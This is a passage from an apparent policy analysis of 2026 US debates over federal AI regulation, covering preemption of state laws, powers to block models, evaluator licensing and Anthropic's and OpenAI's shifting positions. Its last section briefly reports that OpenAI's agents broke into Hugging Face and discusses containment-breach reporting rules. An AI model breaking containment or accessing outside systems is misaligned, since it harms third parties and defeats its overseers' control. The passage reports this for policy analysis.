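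Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft and promised to revise part of it. In the statement thezvi reproduces, he said Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". The revised text would state more clearly that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also said Anthropic was working on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

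He was less accommodating about blocking. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but still apply "a meaningful standard", because someone could abuse the power. thezvi replied that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

The dispute over harm levels doesn't fit Yandle's theory neatly. Cimino pointed out that the draft's minimum harm for blocking a model (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries) came from existing California law and hadn't changed since 2025. Many safety advocates had accepted it as a compromise. thezvi agreed that the figures had always been a compromise, but thought advocates no longer needed to accept it because their political position had improved.

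### After the midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. From January they will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November that would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. According to that report, Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

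Those changes would keep the advocates' support but remove much of what the bill offered the industry. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective and that companies wanted one harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor provides a single approach only if states choose not to go further. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave real conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. Stronger federal rules would make the choice between a floor and a ceiling matter less to both men.

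Schruers also argued that inconsistent state rules hurt small businesses most. That may be true of age-verification rules, one of his examples, but small businesses have almost no obligations under the threshold laws.

A floor can also be hard to apply, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, so the 72-hour deadline would apply. It is harder to say whether New York's charge to fund its AI office protects anyone more than a federal fee does.

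Amodei endorsed a federal floor on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, discussed Amodei's essay in the context of the coming change of control in Congress. The Greek news site Infocom described the proposals in more detail. The table compares the proposals with the two bills.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's essay (30 November) |
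|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overrides state rules in much the same areas | Federal minimum; states may go further |
| Blocking a model | Commerce Department can suspend it in an emergency | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Government can stop training or release when capabilities outrun safeguards |
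| Evaluators | Commerce Department licenses them | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Liability | Keeps generally applicable law | Keeps state common law | Developers remain liable even if they follow the new rules |

Within about six weeks, Amodei had adopted the position of Anthropic's October critics on state laws and evaluators. Accepting a floor means giving up most of S in the profit formula above, so the change is moderate evidence against the view that Anthropic wanted a federal law mainly to escape state ones. The evidence isn't stronger because the Democratic victory had already made a ceiling unlikely, so Amodei may have given up something Anthropic could no longer get.

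Amodei also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait on its own. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a leader's advantage. Smaller rivals would have longer to catch up, which would make it a strange request from a company trying to hold them back. His support for tighter chip export controls serves Anthropic's commercial interest more directly, since the controls would slow its Chinese competitors.

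Altman and Brockman published their own article a few hours later, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had already said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. According to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the new article proposed that companies prove their safeguards at successive levels of capability. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to others, but their article described no role for government or means of enforcement.

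This was a smaller change for Brockman than it appears, because a voluntary industry standard is compatible with the campaign against state regulation that he had paid for. Amodei and Altman agreed on the danger and the need to slow down, but not on who should be able to make a company do so.

The article also suggested basing the threshold on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rather than on a count of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

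*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that Leading the Future's spokesman said AI legislation requires. To override a presidential veto, if every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Going ahead without Obernolte would therefore do Trahan little harm in the House but could keep her bill from becoming law.

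### Size or clauses

Developer size is a poor predictor of these alliances. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, both incumbents, gave money to opposite sides of the same primary. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, and a16z, which speaks for "Little Tech", both supported the 2025 ban. Anthropic changed its position on state laws between October and November, though its size did not change in any way that would matter under a threshold.

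Preemption divides the actors most clearly. In late 2026, Leading the Future and CCIA wanted a single national rulebook, while EPIC, Trahan, the state lawmakers and eventually Amodei wanted states to keep some power to regulate. Even on this issue, the groups overlap. Fiefia told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of threshold laws, and that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he also planned to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.

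Anthropic and the advocates split over the power to block models and the licensing of evaluators, though they agreed with each other on more than either did with Leading the Future. Both disputes were about how strict a law should be for the companies it covers. Under either bill, a developer with little revenue would have been exempt from most of the disputed duties.

Liability has divided the parties much less in 2026 than it did over SB 1047. Cimino said Anthropic's draft preserved state common law on liability, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply. Liability would probably divide them again if a bill made developers newly responsible for harm, as SB 1047 would have.

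Musk's record also fits the explanation that support for a law depends on its clauses. He supported SB 1047, a threshold law about catastrophes, but his company xAI later sued over Colorado's AI Act, which regulated particular uses of AI. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

### The export directive and the Hugging Face breach

Two events in the summer of 2026 could explain some of these shifts without either coalition theory. In June the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

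The directive gave incumbents a reason to want a statute that specifies who can stop a model, on what grounds and for how long. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that executives at frontier companies considered the government's improvised controls more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

Anthropic's June framework called for an agency that could block or withdraw AI models. Amodei cited the aviation regulator as an example and argued that models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By October, after the suspension, the company's draft required a court order and barred every other agency from suspending a model.

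The directive explains less about why Anthropic originally wanted binding rules. In his June essay, Amodei cited the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious cybersecurity risks, and wrote that transparency laws were "not enough". The directive also doesn't explain why Amodei supported stricter state laws in November, since the suspension came from the federal government.

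The breach can't have caused the earlier alliances, because Obernolte and Trahan had already released their draft in June and Illinois had enacted its audit law. But the breach did change what people wanted from the FRONTIER Act. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover model containment, as Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

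Anthropic's draft then required developers to report models that break containment and gain access to outside systems. It would also have let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. thezvi called the second change a big improvement and thought it would have been politically impossible before the breach. He also argued against the draft's harm levels because the breach, which caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths, would not have met them.

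The breach is a weaker explanation than the election for the change on preemption, because it happened four months before Trahan's new outline and the election only 16 days before. But the two causes overlap. NDTV Profit attributes voters' growing concern about AI partly to a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks and partly to opposition to data centres, and that concern helped elect some of the legislators who will vote on the bill.
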